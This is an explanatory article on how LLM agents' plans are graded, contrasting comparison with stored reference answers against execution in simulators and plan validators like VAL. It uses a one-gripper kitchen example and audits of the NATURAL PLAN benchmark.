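# Scoring LLM agents' plans by running them in a simulator

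## Plans, simulators and reference answers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions in an environment outside the model, such as clicking through websites, editing files, calling other programs or steering a robot. Most jobs worth giving to an agent take several actions, and later actions depend on earlier ones, so the agent needs a plan, which is a sequence of actions meant to get from a starting situation to a goal. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for LLM planning, gives the example of a household robot that has to put a pan on the dining table. Its plan includes going to the stove and taking the pan. The survey also covers online shopping, planning trips on a budget, scheduling meetings and solving puzzles.

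One way to measure how well an agent plans is to compare each plan with a stored correct answer. Another is to run the plan in a simulated environment and see what happens.

### What a planning task consists of

A state is a full description of the simulated world at one moment. For a kitchen, it might include where each object is and whether the cupboard is open. Every action has preconditions, which must be true in the state before the agent can carry it out, and effects, the changes it makes to the state. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) adds the convention that anything an action's effects do not mention stays the same. This makes actions much shorter to describe. For example, we can define picking up a mug without having to specify that the plate stays where it is.

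The goal is a list of goal conditions, each a testable statement that must be true for the task to count as done. The goal usually concerns only part of the state. If the goal is a closed cupboard, every state with a closed cupboard is a goal state, wherever the mug is.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write the whole task as a tuple:

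$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the start state and $G$ the set of goal states. The transition function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It is undefined when the action's preconditions fail in that state, which means the action is impossible there. The rules that define $\gamma$ are the transition model. A simulator is a program that holds a state, applies actions to it using a transition model and reports the result.

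Most of the grading methods rely on whether a plan is executable and whether it is valid. Take a plan $\langle a_1, \ldots, a_T \rangle$ and let $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ be the state after step $t$. The plan is executable if the preconditions of each action $a_t$ hold in $s_{t-1}$, so that every $s_t$ exists. It is valid if it is executable and the final state $s_T$ is in $G$. The trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions.

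These definitions use only the plan and the task, so a plan's validity does not depend on any other plan. The tuple does not include a reference answer.

The tuple also leaves out chance. Li and colleagues use a more general model, the Markov decision process, in which an action can lead to several next states, each with some probability, so the same plan can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Real tasks also often have constraints beyond the goal, such as a budget, an order of steps or a safety rule, and a plan can reach the goal while breaking them.

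An agent may write its complete plan before executing anything (offline planning) or choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one (online planning). The definitions fit both cases because an online agent's actions also form a sequence once the episode ends.

### Comparing and running

Grading by reference answer requires a stored correct plan, action list or result, and a rule for comparing an agent's output with it. The strictest rule is an exact match. Softer rules give partial credit. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) takes several of the most efficient plans for each problem and picks the one closest in structure to the LLM's plan. It then pairs off the actions in the two plans, giving a full point for the right action in the right position and half a point for the right action in the wrong position. Comparison takes little compute, requires no model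 of the world, and suits tasks that have one right answer. Its typical mistake is the false reject, in which the grader fails a correct plan because it differs from the stored one.

To grade a plan by simulation, the grader needs the start state, the transition model and the goal. The simulator applies the actions in order and, if every precondition holds, tests the goal conditions on the final state. Any plan that passes counts as correct, including plans nobody had thought of. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), a work on training LLMs to reason, uses this rule for ordinary plan-writing tasks because one problem can have several valid plans. It uses a reference answer only when the task asks for the lowest-cost or highest-cost plan. A conventional planning program then computes the optimal cost, and the LLM's plan must be valid and match that number. Someone has to write the transition model, though,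 and a mistake in it can make the grader reject valid plans (false rejects) or pass wrong ones (false accepts).

### A kitchen with one gripper

A small example shows where the two methods differ. A robot with one gripper faces a closed cupboard and a table with a mug and a plate on it. The goal has three conditions: the mug is in the cupboard, the plate is in the cupboard, and the cupboard is closed. The robot can perform four kinds of action.

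| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick (an object) | object on the table, gripper empty | robot holds the object |
| put (an object) | robot holds the object, cupboard open | object in the cupboard, gripper empty |
| open | cupboard closed, gripper empty | cupboard open |
| close | cupboard open, gripper empty | cupboard closed |

This world has only 16 states. Each of the two objects is on the table, in the gripper or in the cupboard, and the gripper cannot hold both. That leaves eight arrangements, each possible with the cupboard open or closed. Exactly one of the 16 states satisfies the goal.

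Suppose the test's author has stored plan A as the reference answer, and agents submit plans B to E.

| Plan | Actions | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | open, pick mug, put mug, pick plate, put plate, close | valid |
| B | open, pick plate, put plate, pick mug, put mug, close | valid |
| C | pick mug, open, put mug, pick plate, put plate, close | fails at step 2 |
| D | open, pick mug, put mug, close, open, pick plate, put plate, close | valid |
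| E | open, pick mug, put mug, pick plate, put plate | executable, but misses the goal |

B is plan A with the plate first. D wastes two steps on closing the cupboard and opening it again, but it ends in the right state, so it is valid. (A constraint of at most six actions would rule it out.)

C fails even though it reads well. A person could pick up the mug and open the cupboard with the other hand, but this robot has only one gripper. After the first step the gripper holds the mug, and opening the cupboard requires an empty gripper, so C is not executable. Changing the second step would not help, because the robot has no possible actions while it holds the mug and the cupboard is closed. It cannot even put the mug back on the table.

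Every action in E works. The mug and the plate end up in the cupboard, but the cupboard stays open. E is executable but not valid, because it meets only two of the three goal conditions.

An exact comparison with A grades C and E correctly but wrongly rejects B and D. A comparison that ignores the order of the actions accepts B, but it also accepts C, which consists of the same six actions as A. To accept B's order and reject C's, the grader needs the rule that the gripper must be empty to open the cupboard, and that rule is part of the transition model.

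### How many plans one reference misses

With more objects the false rejects multiply. Put $n$ objects on the table. Each needs one pick and one put, and the cupboard has to open and close at least once, so no valid plan has fewer than $2n + 2$ actions. In a plan of exactly that length:

- Opening comes first, since a robot that picks something up beforehand gets stuck as in plan C.
- Closing comes last, since the cupboard closes only once and everything has to be inside by then.
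- In between, every pick leads straight to the put for the same object, because a robot with a full gripper can do nothing else.

Only the order of the objects can still vary, and $n$ objects have $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \cdots \times 1$ orders. The mug and the plate therefore give two plans, A and B. Five objects give 120 equally short plans and ten give 3,628,800, but a single reference plan covers only one of them.

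These are only the shortest plans. If the robot may take eight steps over the mug and the plate, there are six more valid plans, including D. In these, the robot opens the cupboard twice and can divide the two objects between the two openings in three ways, each in either order. With no limit on length, the number of valid plans is infinite, since the robot can open and close the cupboard any number of times.

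The problem is easy to show in the kitchen example because the objects are independent of one another. If the task required the plate to go in first, only one shortest plan would remain, and a single reference would cover it. The harm from using a single reference therefore depends on how much freedom real tasks leave.

Standard test problems in automated planning often have many valid plans. Fox and Long, in *The Detection and Exploitation of Symmetry in Planning Problems*, pointed out that in a task where balls travel in pairs, the order of the pairs doesn't affect the length of the shortest plan. They wanted to speed up planning programs, which typically search through all the orders anyway. Speck and colleagues later counted the plans for problems from planning competitions held between 1998 and 2023. Among the problems they could count, the median had more than 100 plans no longer than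 the best known length (which is not always the shortest possible), and the largest had more than $10^{15}$. When they allowed plans up to 50% longer, the median rose above a million. A test author could store both plans for the mug and the plate, or all 120 for five objects, but storing $10^{15}$ plans is impractical.

### Where the method comes from

Checking plans by running them predates LLMs. In 1998 the computer scientist Drew McDermott released PDDL, now usually read as the Planning Domain Definition Language, which became the standard notation for actions, preconditions, effects and goals. McDermott's maxim for it was "physics, not advice". Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, take this to mean that the language should express how the world behaves and leave out hints on how to search for a plan. This is a large part of why PDDL works for grading, because a description of the world's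 physics applies to any plan, whether a search program, a person or an LLM wrote it.

McDermott also wrote a simple plan checker. Fox and Long needed a stronger one when they organised the 2002 international planning competition, which left them with about 5,000 plans to check, some with overlapping actions and changing quantities. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the validator they used, which is still the usual tool for checking PDDL plans.

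Household simulators have a separate origin. In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to write everyday activities as programs, which were sequences of simple instructions such as walking to the television and switching it on. They collected 2,821 programs and built a simulator in a game engine where an animated figure could carry out the most common actions. They wanted to drive a robot-like character and produce labelled video, not to grade programs. If a program mentioned an object that the home lacked, their system added the object to the scene before the run, so it could run some programs that a strict grader would have failed.

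Their collection also provides good evidence about reference answers. Puig and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's programs for the same activity as the length of the longest sequence of instructions that both contained in the same order, divided by the length of the longer program. The average was 0.40 for watching television, 0.26 for making coffee and 0.04 for cleaning. Some of the variation between programs arises because people pictured different jobs under one name, such as "clean", so it overstates how many ways there are to do one fixed task. Crowd workers rated a sample of 100 programs and judged 64% complete, 28% missing minor steps and 8% missing crucial ones. A grader that drew its reference at random from such a collection would get a plan missing crucial steps about one time in twelve.

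Simulator testing of LLM-written plans began in 2022, when *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested them in VirtualHome. Researchers soon began checking LLM-written plans with validators from classical planning as well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave LLMs 360 new PDDL tasks and counted a task as solved only if the validator VAL passed the plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, far more than any of the kitchen plans in VirtualHome.

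In that study the LLMs read the formal PDDL description. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues hide it from the agent, which gets the task in ordinary prose, much as a user might write it. They use the underlying PDDL model to check whether each action is possible and whether the goal has been reached.

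## Grading a plan against a reference answer

The strictest rule, an exact match with the reference answer, rejects every other correct plan. Looser rules accept more correct plans, but they also tend to accept wrong ones, because comparing two plans doesn't show whether a difference between them is harmless or breaks a precondition.

### Exact match and overlap

Exact match rejects plans like B and D in the kitchen, and it can reject even the reference plan, because a program first has to extract the actions from the agent's text and agents phrase actions differently. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs scheduling problems with a single example in the prompt. They traced many of the errors in one task to answers that didn't follow the required format.

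A softer rule gives credit for overlap, using the measure that Puig and colleagues applied to household programs. It relies on the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest list of actions shared in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a plan $P$ and a reference $R$:

$$\text{score}(P, R) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(P, R)|}{\max(|P|, |R|)}$$

With plan A as the reference, the other kitchen plans score as follows.

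| Plan | Actions shared with A | Length of longer plan | Score | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | valid |
| C | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | fails at step 2 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | valid |
| E | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | misses the goal |

Both wrong plans (C and E) score higher than both correct alternatives (B and D), so no pass mark separates the two groups. A mark of 0.8 passes C and E and fails B and D, while a mark low enough to pass B passes every plan.

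The score depends on how many actions are out of place, which has little to do with whether the plan works. Plan C has only one action out of place, but that leaves the robot stuck. Plan B moves a pick-and-put pair, which is harmless, but it receives twice Plan C's penalty.

Longer tasks make this worse. Suppose the reference plan puts away ten objects and an agent puts away the same ten in reverse order. Both plans have 22 actions, but the only ones that match in order are the opening, the closing and one pick-and-put pair, so the agent's correct plan scores 4/22, or 0.18. A plan identical to the reference except that it never closes the cupboard scores 21/22, or 0.95.

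Longest common subsequence (LCS) is a reasonable measure of how similar two plans are, but the programs different people write for the same household activity overlap so little that a low score is weak evidence of a mistake.

### Matching tool calls

Agents that work through software act by calling tools. A call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for example a weather tool with the city set to Oslo. In the kitchen, "pick" would be the tool and "mug" the argument.

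LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, publishes a testing package with four ways of comparing an agent's tool calls with a reference. By default, two calls count as equal only if both the tool and the arguments match.

| Mode | What the agent's calls must be | Kitchen plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | the reference's calls in the same order | A |
| Unordered | the reference's calls in any order | A, B, C |
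| Superset | all of the reference's calls, with extras allowed | A, B, C, D |
| Subset | nothing beyond the reference's calls | A, B, C, E |

In the last row, D's second "open" and second "close" count as extra calls. Every mode that passes B also passes C, since the two contain the same calls.

Arguments raise a similar problem. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating LLMs and agents, lets a tester require equal arguments, require the reference's arguments but allow extra ones, or ignore arguments. Requiring equality can fail good runs. *EnvFactory* (2026), a work on training tool-using agents, gives the example of a "limit" parameter, which may vary between equally valid runs, and notes that independent read-only calls can come in different orders. Ignoring arguments can pass bad runs. If the kitchen robot picked and put the mug twice and never touched the plate, its list of tool names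 would be identical to plan A's.

*AuditKIT* scores a plan by pairing the agent's calls with matching calls in the reference so that as many as possible have a partner. (Giving each call the first partner that fits could use up one that a later call needs.) Precision is the share of the agent's calls that have a partner, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that do. B and C score 1 on both. D has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, while E has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.83. On F1, the usual way of combining precision and recall, D scores 0.86 and E scores 0.91, so a wrong plan (E) again scores higher than a correct one (D).

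*AuditKIT* describes its call scores as measures of adherence to the reference, not task success. The scores can also be too high, since an agent may make all the right calls and then ignore the results. A tester can list several acceptable routes, and the toolkit compares the agent with whichever fits best, so B avoids a low score if the tester listed its route. For tests of tool calling, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes checking the grader more directly by comparing its verdicts with those of an expert who assesses the whole run.

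### Matching step graphs

Instead of storing one order, a test author can store which steps depend on which. In a step graph, each action is a node, and an arrow between two actions means that the first has to come earlier. The kitchen graph has two branches:

- open → pick mug → put mug → close
- open → pick plate → put plate → close

A plan passes if it contains exactly these actions and respects every arrow. A and B pass, C fails because it picks up the mug before opening the cupboard, and E fails because it never closes the cupboard. The rule is wrong only about D, which it fails for having two extra steps.

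But the graph would also pass this plan: open, pick mug, pick plate, put mug, put plate, close. The plan follows every arrow, but a robot with one gripper can't hold the mug and the plate at the same time. The two branches can interleave in six ways, and only two of them are executable. The robot must finish with one object before it starts on the other, in either order, and the graph can't express this rule because an arrow can only express a fixed order.

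For $n$ objects, the graph allows $(2n)!/2^n$ orders, but only $n!$ of them work. With five objects, 120 of the 113,400 orders are valid. Storing a separate graph for every order of the objects would amount to listing all the plans again.

A carelessly built graph also loses some of the benefit. Suppose the graph has an arrow from each step of plan A to the next, and the grader counts how many of these five arrows a plan reproduces. B would score two and C would score three. To build a good step graph, the author has to work out which orders matter and why, which is already much of the work of writing a transition model.

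### NATURAL PLAN and tasks with one answer

Test authors can also write tasks that have only one correct answer. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues tried this in *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), a Google DeepMind benchmark with 1,600 trip-planning tasks, 1,000 meeting-planning tasks and 1,000 calendar tasks. The prompt includes all the information an LLM needs, such as which cities have direct flights.

For each trip, they drew three to ten European cities at random and gave each a stay of two to seven days. They then added requirements to be in certain cities on certain days until, by their account, only one itinerary was possible, so exact match seemed unlikely to reject a valid plan. The prompt included five solved examples so that the LLMs would follow their format, and a program extracted the day, origin and destination of every flight. A trip counted as correct only if all of these matched the reference.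 *Object Aligner* (2026), a paper on scoring structured outputs, still reports exact match as the official metric for the trip tasks.

One example is a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London to each of the other two cities, and the traveller wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14.

The stays add up to 16 days, two more than the trip lasts. They fit only if each of the two flight days counts as a day in both the departure city and the arrival city. In general, a trip to $N$ cities has $N - 1$ flight days, so the stays must add up to the length of the trip plus $N - 1$.

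London has to come in the middle, because Reykjavik and Bucharest have no direct flight between them. That leaves two orders:

- Reykjavik on days 1–7, London on days 7–10, Bucharest on days 10–14
- Bucharest on days 1–5, London on days 5–8, Reykjavik on days 8–14

The friend rules out the second itinerary, so only one remains. If the LLM follows the template, grading by exact match with that itinerary can't mark a correct trip wrong.

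Some evidence suggests that the low scores in the original test mostly reflected real errors. GPT-4o solved only 3.7% of the trips, and Zheng and colleagues checked ten of its failures by hand. Seven broke the rule about direct flights and three broke the date requirements. In this small sample, none was a correct trip that merely differed from the reference.

Grading against a reference works less well for the other two kinds of task. Zheng and colleagues also meant the calendar tasks to have a single solution, partly by asking for the earliest available time. This works well when the task includes that request, but one of their printed examples asks for any half hour that suits both Harold and Patrick. Harold is free all day, and Patrick is free from 9:30 to 10:30 and for half an hour from 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The reference answer is 9:30, so exact match fails a meeting at 10:00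 or at any of the four later times, even though these would suit them just as well.

In the meeting tasks, the aim is to see as many friends as possible in a day, and plans can easily tie. In another printed example, John is available in the morning. Joseph is available from 4:15 to 6:30 p.m. and needs at least 105 minutes, while Andrew is available elsewhere from 4:30 to 6:15 p.m. and needs at least 30. Nobody can see both Joseph and Andrew, because a meeting with Joseph has to start by 4:45 and can't end before 6:00. The reference plan is to meet John and Joseph. A plan to meet John and Andrew also includes two friends, but it doesn't match the reference.

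### An audit of the benchmark

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues ran into these problems while testing a system that translates tasks into PDDL (*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, 2025). The 2026 version of their paper includes these scores for two LLMs without the system, averaged over three runs of 50 problems each.

| Model | Calendar | Meeting | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
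| Gemini-3-flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

The two models score about the same on meetings but differ by 93 points on trips. It would be odd if a model that schedules meetings this well could barely put a few cities in order.

La Malfa and colleagues inspected the tasks by hand because the trip scores were poor. They found that some calendar tasks, like Harold and Patrick's, had several valid answers but only one stored, and that the reference for trip tasks counts a travel day for both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city the traveller leaves. They don't report this difference for GPT-5.4, so the counting rule is a plausible but unproven explanation for the 5.3%.

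On the London trip, an LLM that counts this way would end seven days in Reykjavik on day 7, four in London on day 11 and five in Bucharest on day 16. It would then have to overrun the trip by two days or cut a stay short. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in the original tests, when Zheng and colleagues asked it to check a 14-day trip with stays of 5, 5 and 6 days, the same as in the reference. It objected that the trip was too long, adding the stays up to 15 days instead of 16, and wrongly shortened two of them by a day each.

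A simulator would reject these trips too. If it used the benchmark's counting rule, it would reject them because they overrun or miss a required stay. If it counted each day once, it would reject every possible trip, including the reference, because 16 days don't fit into 14. The task is ambiguous, and a sentence in the prompt explaining how to count flight days would fix it. In the calendar problem, the task is clear but the stored answer is too narrow. A simulator would fix that by accepting all six times that suit Harold and Patrick.

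Gemini-3-flash's score of 98.4% suggests that most of the trips in the sample have only one valid itinerary, provided that the grader was strict about what counted as a match. If many of the trips had several, a model choosing freely among them would often miss the stored one.

### Letting an LLM judge the match

That proviso matters because La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, rather than exact match, to judge whether each plan corresponded to the reference. An LLM judge can disregard differences in wording, which solves the formatting problem, but its verdicts on the same output can vary. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 outputs three times and compared the highest and lowest success rates. For GPT-5.4 on its own, the gap was 12 points on meeting planning and averaged 6.8 points over seven tasks. With their PDDL system, the gap reached 10 points on one task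 and averaged 3.7.

This variation is small compared with the 93-point gap on trips, where the judge's verdicts on GPT-5.4 varied by only 2 points, but large compared with many of the differences researchers care about. On meeting planning, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% alone and 81.3% with the PDDL system, and using a different grading run could easily reverse that order. Some of the variation came from classical planning tasks, where a validator such as VAL would return the same verdict every time.

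A judge can also treat the reference as one solution among several. *CIPO* (2026), a work on how agents choose tools, does this because exact matching may understate success when an agent uses equivalent tools or another valid order. Its judge sees the task, the reference calls, the agent's calls with their outputs, and the final answer, and it grades each run five times. This should reduce false rejects, but the instructions are lenient. If the choice of tool and arguments is reasonable, an error returned by the simulator doesn't count against the agent, and the main results count partial completion as success. A judge that followed these instructions might excuse plan C, since opening the cupboard is a perfectly reasonable thing to try. (*CIPO* also reports stricter checks, including one based on the environment.)

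### Replacing the reference with constraints

Several groups have kept NATURAL PLAN's tasks and dropped its reference itineraries. Amonkar and colleagues wrote out the constraints by hand for 100 tasks of each kind and accepted any answer that met them all. A later study by Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, ran each meeting plan step by step, checking travel times, the friends' availability and the minimum length of each meeting. A plan also had to include at least as many friends as the reference, but it didn't have to copy the reference plan, so a day with John and Andrew would pass.

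The published scores are only indirect evidence of how many correct plans exact match had been failing. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) wrote programs to check trip and meeting plans against the requirements. With one attempt per task, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 20.6% of their trip tasks and 20.8% of their meeting tasks. Zheng and colleagues had reported 25.6% and 23.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash under exact match. The prompts and the selection of tasks differed, so the drop itself means little. Still, if exact match had been failing many correct plans, the scores from the checking programs would probably be noticeably higher.

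In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) score trips by the share of constraints met instead of by comparison with a reference. They say that many valid trips differ from the reference, for instance by visiting the cities in another feasible order. Two of the researchers read 100 trips themselves, and their checker matched their reading exactly on 95.

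They don't say how many valid trips exact match had failed, though, and the trip task they print, an 18-day trip to six cities, has only one solution. The dates fix Tallinn on days 1–4, Bucharest on days 6–10 and Dublin on days 10–14. The five days in Split fit only at the end, so the short stays in Prague and Budapest must come between Tallinn and Bucharest. Tallinn has a direct flight to Prague and none to Budapest, so Prague comes first. Their claim may hold for other trips in the set, but without a count it is hard to give it much weight against the original design and Gemini-3-flash's score. The case against exact match is much stronger for the calendar and meeting tasks.

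### Where a reference answer is enough

When a task has one correct answer and the prompt makes clear what it is, exact match is hard to improve on because it gives the same grade every time. Both studies led by Amonkar check constraints for calendars and meetings but keep exact match for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Checking the clues separately would take more work and produce the same grades. Amonkar and colleagues covered only 100 tasks of each kind from NATURAL PLAN because writing constraints by hand takes a lot of work, whereas exact match could have graded all of them.

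A reference is also appropriate when the agent must follow a particular procedure. LangChain gives the example of an agent that must look up a policy before authorising an action. If the agent does these in the reverse order, the final state may be the same, but the agent has still done something wrong. Strict matching catches this error, but a simulator that tests only the final state would miss it unless the test's author added the order of the steps as a constraint.

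Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, checked PDDL plans with a validator because those tasks allow many plans. They compared trips from NATURAL PLAN with the expected answers because the constraints were supposed to leave only one valid trip, which is a sensible reason. They did the same for calendar answers, which is harder to defend when a task like Harold and Patrick's has six valid answers.

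## How a simulator runs a plan

A simulator grades a plan without a reference answer by applying the plan's actions one at a time and tracking what each one changes.

### The algorithm

A simulator can store a state simply as the set of facts that are true in it. The kitchen starts with four facts: the mug is on the table, the plate is on the table, the cupboard is closed and the gripper is empty. Each action $a$ has three lists: the facts it requires, $\text{pre}(a)$; the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$; and the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$. Picking up the mug requires that the mug is on the table and the gripper is empty. It makes both facts false and adds the fact that the robot holds the mug.

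The simulator then works through the plan:

1. Load the start state $s_0$.
2. Read the next line and split it into an action and its objects, such as "pick" and "mug".
3. Reject the line if the action or object doesn't exist, or if the objects are of the wrong number or kind. "Grab mug", "pick fork" and "pick cupboard" all fail here.
4. Check that every fact in $\text{pre}(a_t)$ is in the current state $s_{t-1}$. If one is missing, record the step and the missing fact.
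5. If none is missing, compute the next state: $s_t = (s_{t-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_t)) \cup \text{add}(a_t)$.
6. Write the action and the new state to a log, and return to step 2.
7. After the last action, test each goal condition on the final state.

Plan A produces this log:

| Step | Action | Mug | Plate | Cupboard | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | table | table | closed | empty |
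| 1 | open | table | table | open | empty |
| 2 | pick mug | gripper | table | open | mug |
| 3 | put mug | cupboard | table | open | empty |
| 4 | pick plate | cupboard | gripper | open | plate |
| 5 | put plate | cupboard | cupboard | open | empty |
| 6 | close | cupboard | cupboard | closed | empty |

The last row meets all three goal conditions, so the plan is valid.

Plan C's first action works and leaves the mug in the gripper, the plate on the table and the cupboard closed. The second action fails, and the simulator records "step 2, open: gripper not empty".

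A plan can go wrong before the step that fails. The mistake in C was picking up the mug first, but the robot could do that, so the log shows no error until step 2, when the robot is already stuck.

### VAL

VAL, the validator that Howey, Long and Fox built for the planning competitions, runs essentially this procedure on PDDL. It takes a description of the actions, a description of the problem (the objects, start state and goal) and a plan. Howey and colleagues explain that, by default, VAL reports only that a plan failed. An optional, longer report shows which actions failed, and VAL can add advice on what would have to change.

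*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), a paper on training LLMs with VAL's feedback, shows some of this output. In one example, the goal is a tower with block a on b and b on c. The plan picks up b, stacks it on c, then tries to stack a on b without picking a up. For the first two steps, VAL lists the facts each action deletes and adds. For the third, it identifies "stack a b" as the failing action and prints advice to set "holding a" to true. Stacking a on b also requires that nothing is on top of b, but VAL omits this condition because it is already met.

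Howey and colleagues define the advice by working through the precondition piece by piece. If a required fact is false, the advice is to make it true. If a precondition joins requirements with "and", VAL gives advice for each one that fails, and all of it must be followed. If it joins them with "or", VAL lists the alternatives, and at least one must be met. This matters when preconditions are long. Their example is a factory machine with a complicated list of starting conditions, where the only problem is that nobody has switched it on.

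For plan C, the advice would be to make "gripper empty" true. VAL's advice gives the missing condition but not the action that would achieve it. VAL reports unmet goals in the same way. The documentation of *VAL.js*, a JavaScript package for running VAL, shows the message "Goal not achieved" followed by the fact to set to true. For plan E, that fact would be that the cupboard is closed.

VAL can also check actions that take time and have conditions that must hold throughout. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox (2005) used it to check plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2. One plan scheduled microscope images of a rock called "peanuts", and VAL found that the microscope would be neither in position at the rock nor in focus.

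Quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in the lander's battery, are harder to check. In their 2004 paper, Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition $t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0$ for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so a checker that tested only those two times would accept the plan, even though the expression equals −1 at $t = 1$. VAL therefore has to find where the expression crosses zero.

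All of this assumes the PDDL description is correct. VAL can catch a description that breaks the rules of the notation, but it can't detect a missing precondition. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote descriptions of three planning domains and made 59 errors, only three of which were syntax errors.

VAL is designed to check complete plans, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also use it with online agents. Each time the agent proposes an action, they add it to the actions already carried out and validate the whole list again from the start state. An episode of $T$ actions therefore needs $T(T+1)/2$ action checks. Their longest task takes at least 63 actions, and so at least 2,016 checks, which is very little work for a computer.

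### What happens when an action fails

The algorithm above doesn't say what to do after recording a failed action. Benchmarks use different rules:

| Rule | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Stop | The grader fails the plan and ignores the remaining actions |
| Skip and continue | The state stays the same and the simulator tries the next action in the plan |
| Reject and report | The state stays the same, and the agent sees an error and chooses another action |
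| End as a violation | The episode ends at once and counts as a failure |

Stopping or skipping suits offline plans. Rejecting the action or ending the episode suits online agents, which are still choosing what to do.

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, give the main argument for stopping. The transition model doesn't define any state after an impossible action, so later errors may only be consequences of the first. In Plan C, if the simulator skipped "open" and carried on, the robot would still be holding the mug in front of a closed cupboard. The other four actions would fail too, and the log would contain five errors caused by one mistake. *GAVEL* (2026), a system that checks and repairs LLM-written plans, also stops at the first violation. Its report distinguishes impossible actions from unmet goals and breaches of safety rules.

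The choice of rule can decide whether a plan passes. Suppose an agent submits plan F: open, open, pick mug, put mug, pick plate, put plate, close. The second "open" fails because the cupboard is already open. Under the stop rule, F fails at step 2. Under the skip rule, the remaining actions work exactly as they do in plan A and reach the goal, so F passes if the grader tests only the final state. With that grader, an agent that made this one mistake in every task would score 0% under the stop rule and 100% under the skip rule.

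*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes an LLM playing a game in TextWorld, a simulator for text adventures. The LLM planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The validator rejected the plan at the second command because the chest was already open.

Strictly, F isn't valid because it isn't executable. But the test's author could make it valid by dropping "cupboard closed" from the preconditions of "open", so that opening an open cupboard does nothing. The better choice depends on what the failed action would do in real use. Pulling at an open cupboard door is harmless. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues test agents on jobs such as assigning hospital patients to beds, some of which are dirty or blocked, and they end an online episode at the first impossible action because it could be unsafe. An online call that makes no sense, such as one with a misspelt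 object, only returns an error and leaves the state unchanged, but a single nonexistent object in an offline plan makes the whole plan malformed.

Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, took the opposite approach. Their online agents got an explanation of each failed action and could carry on. Both studies tested GPT-4o, with these success rates:

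| How GPT-4o planned | Stein and colleagues: reject and report | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues: end as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, plan only | 38% | 58% |
| Offline, with written reasoning | 48% | 78% |
| Online, with written reasoning | 75% | 40% |

Online planning did far better in one study and far worse in the other. The failure rule probably explains much of the difference. In the stricter study, impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks across the four models tested. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting these actions without ending the episode would favour online agents. But the studies also used different tasks and prompts. Stein and colleagues included a worked example from the same domain, while the stricter study gave none and replaced object names with random strings. Nobody has run the same agents on the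 same tasks under both rules, so the size of the rule's effect is unknown.

The lenient rule also needs a limit on attempts, or an agent could keep trying actions until something worked. Stein and colleagues allowed twice as many steps as in a plan found by a conventional planner.

### Turning text into actions

An LLM writes a plan as text, but a simulator needs each step as an action and its objects. The program that converts the text can introduce mistakes or remove ones that the agent made.

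The simplest approach is to require a fixed format. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ask for one action per line in a marked block and keep the last block if there are several. If the lines aren't in the expected notation, their extractor instead tries to match short instructions to the list of actions. Only 1.3% of the offline outputs for solvable tasks were malformed, so format errors had little effect on their scores.

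Another option is a table that pairs each allowed phrase with one command. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) uses one for VirtualHome, with 42 actions and 228 objects. For instance, "plug in" always becomes PLUGIN. Such a table is predictable, but it can't handle phrases that aren't in it.

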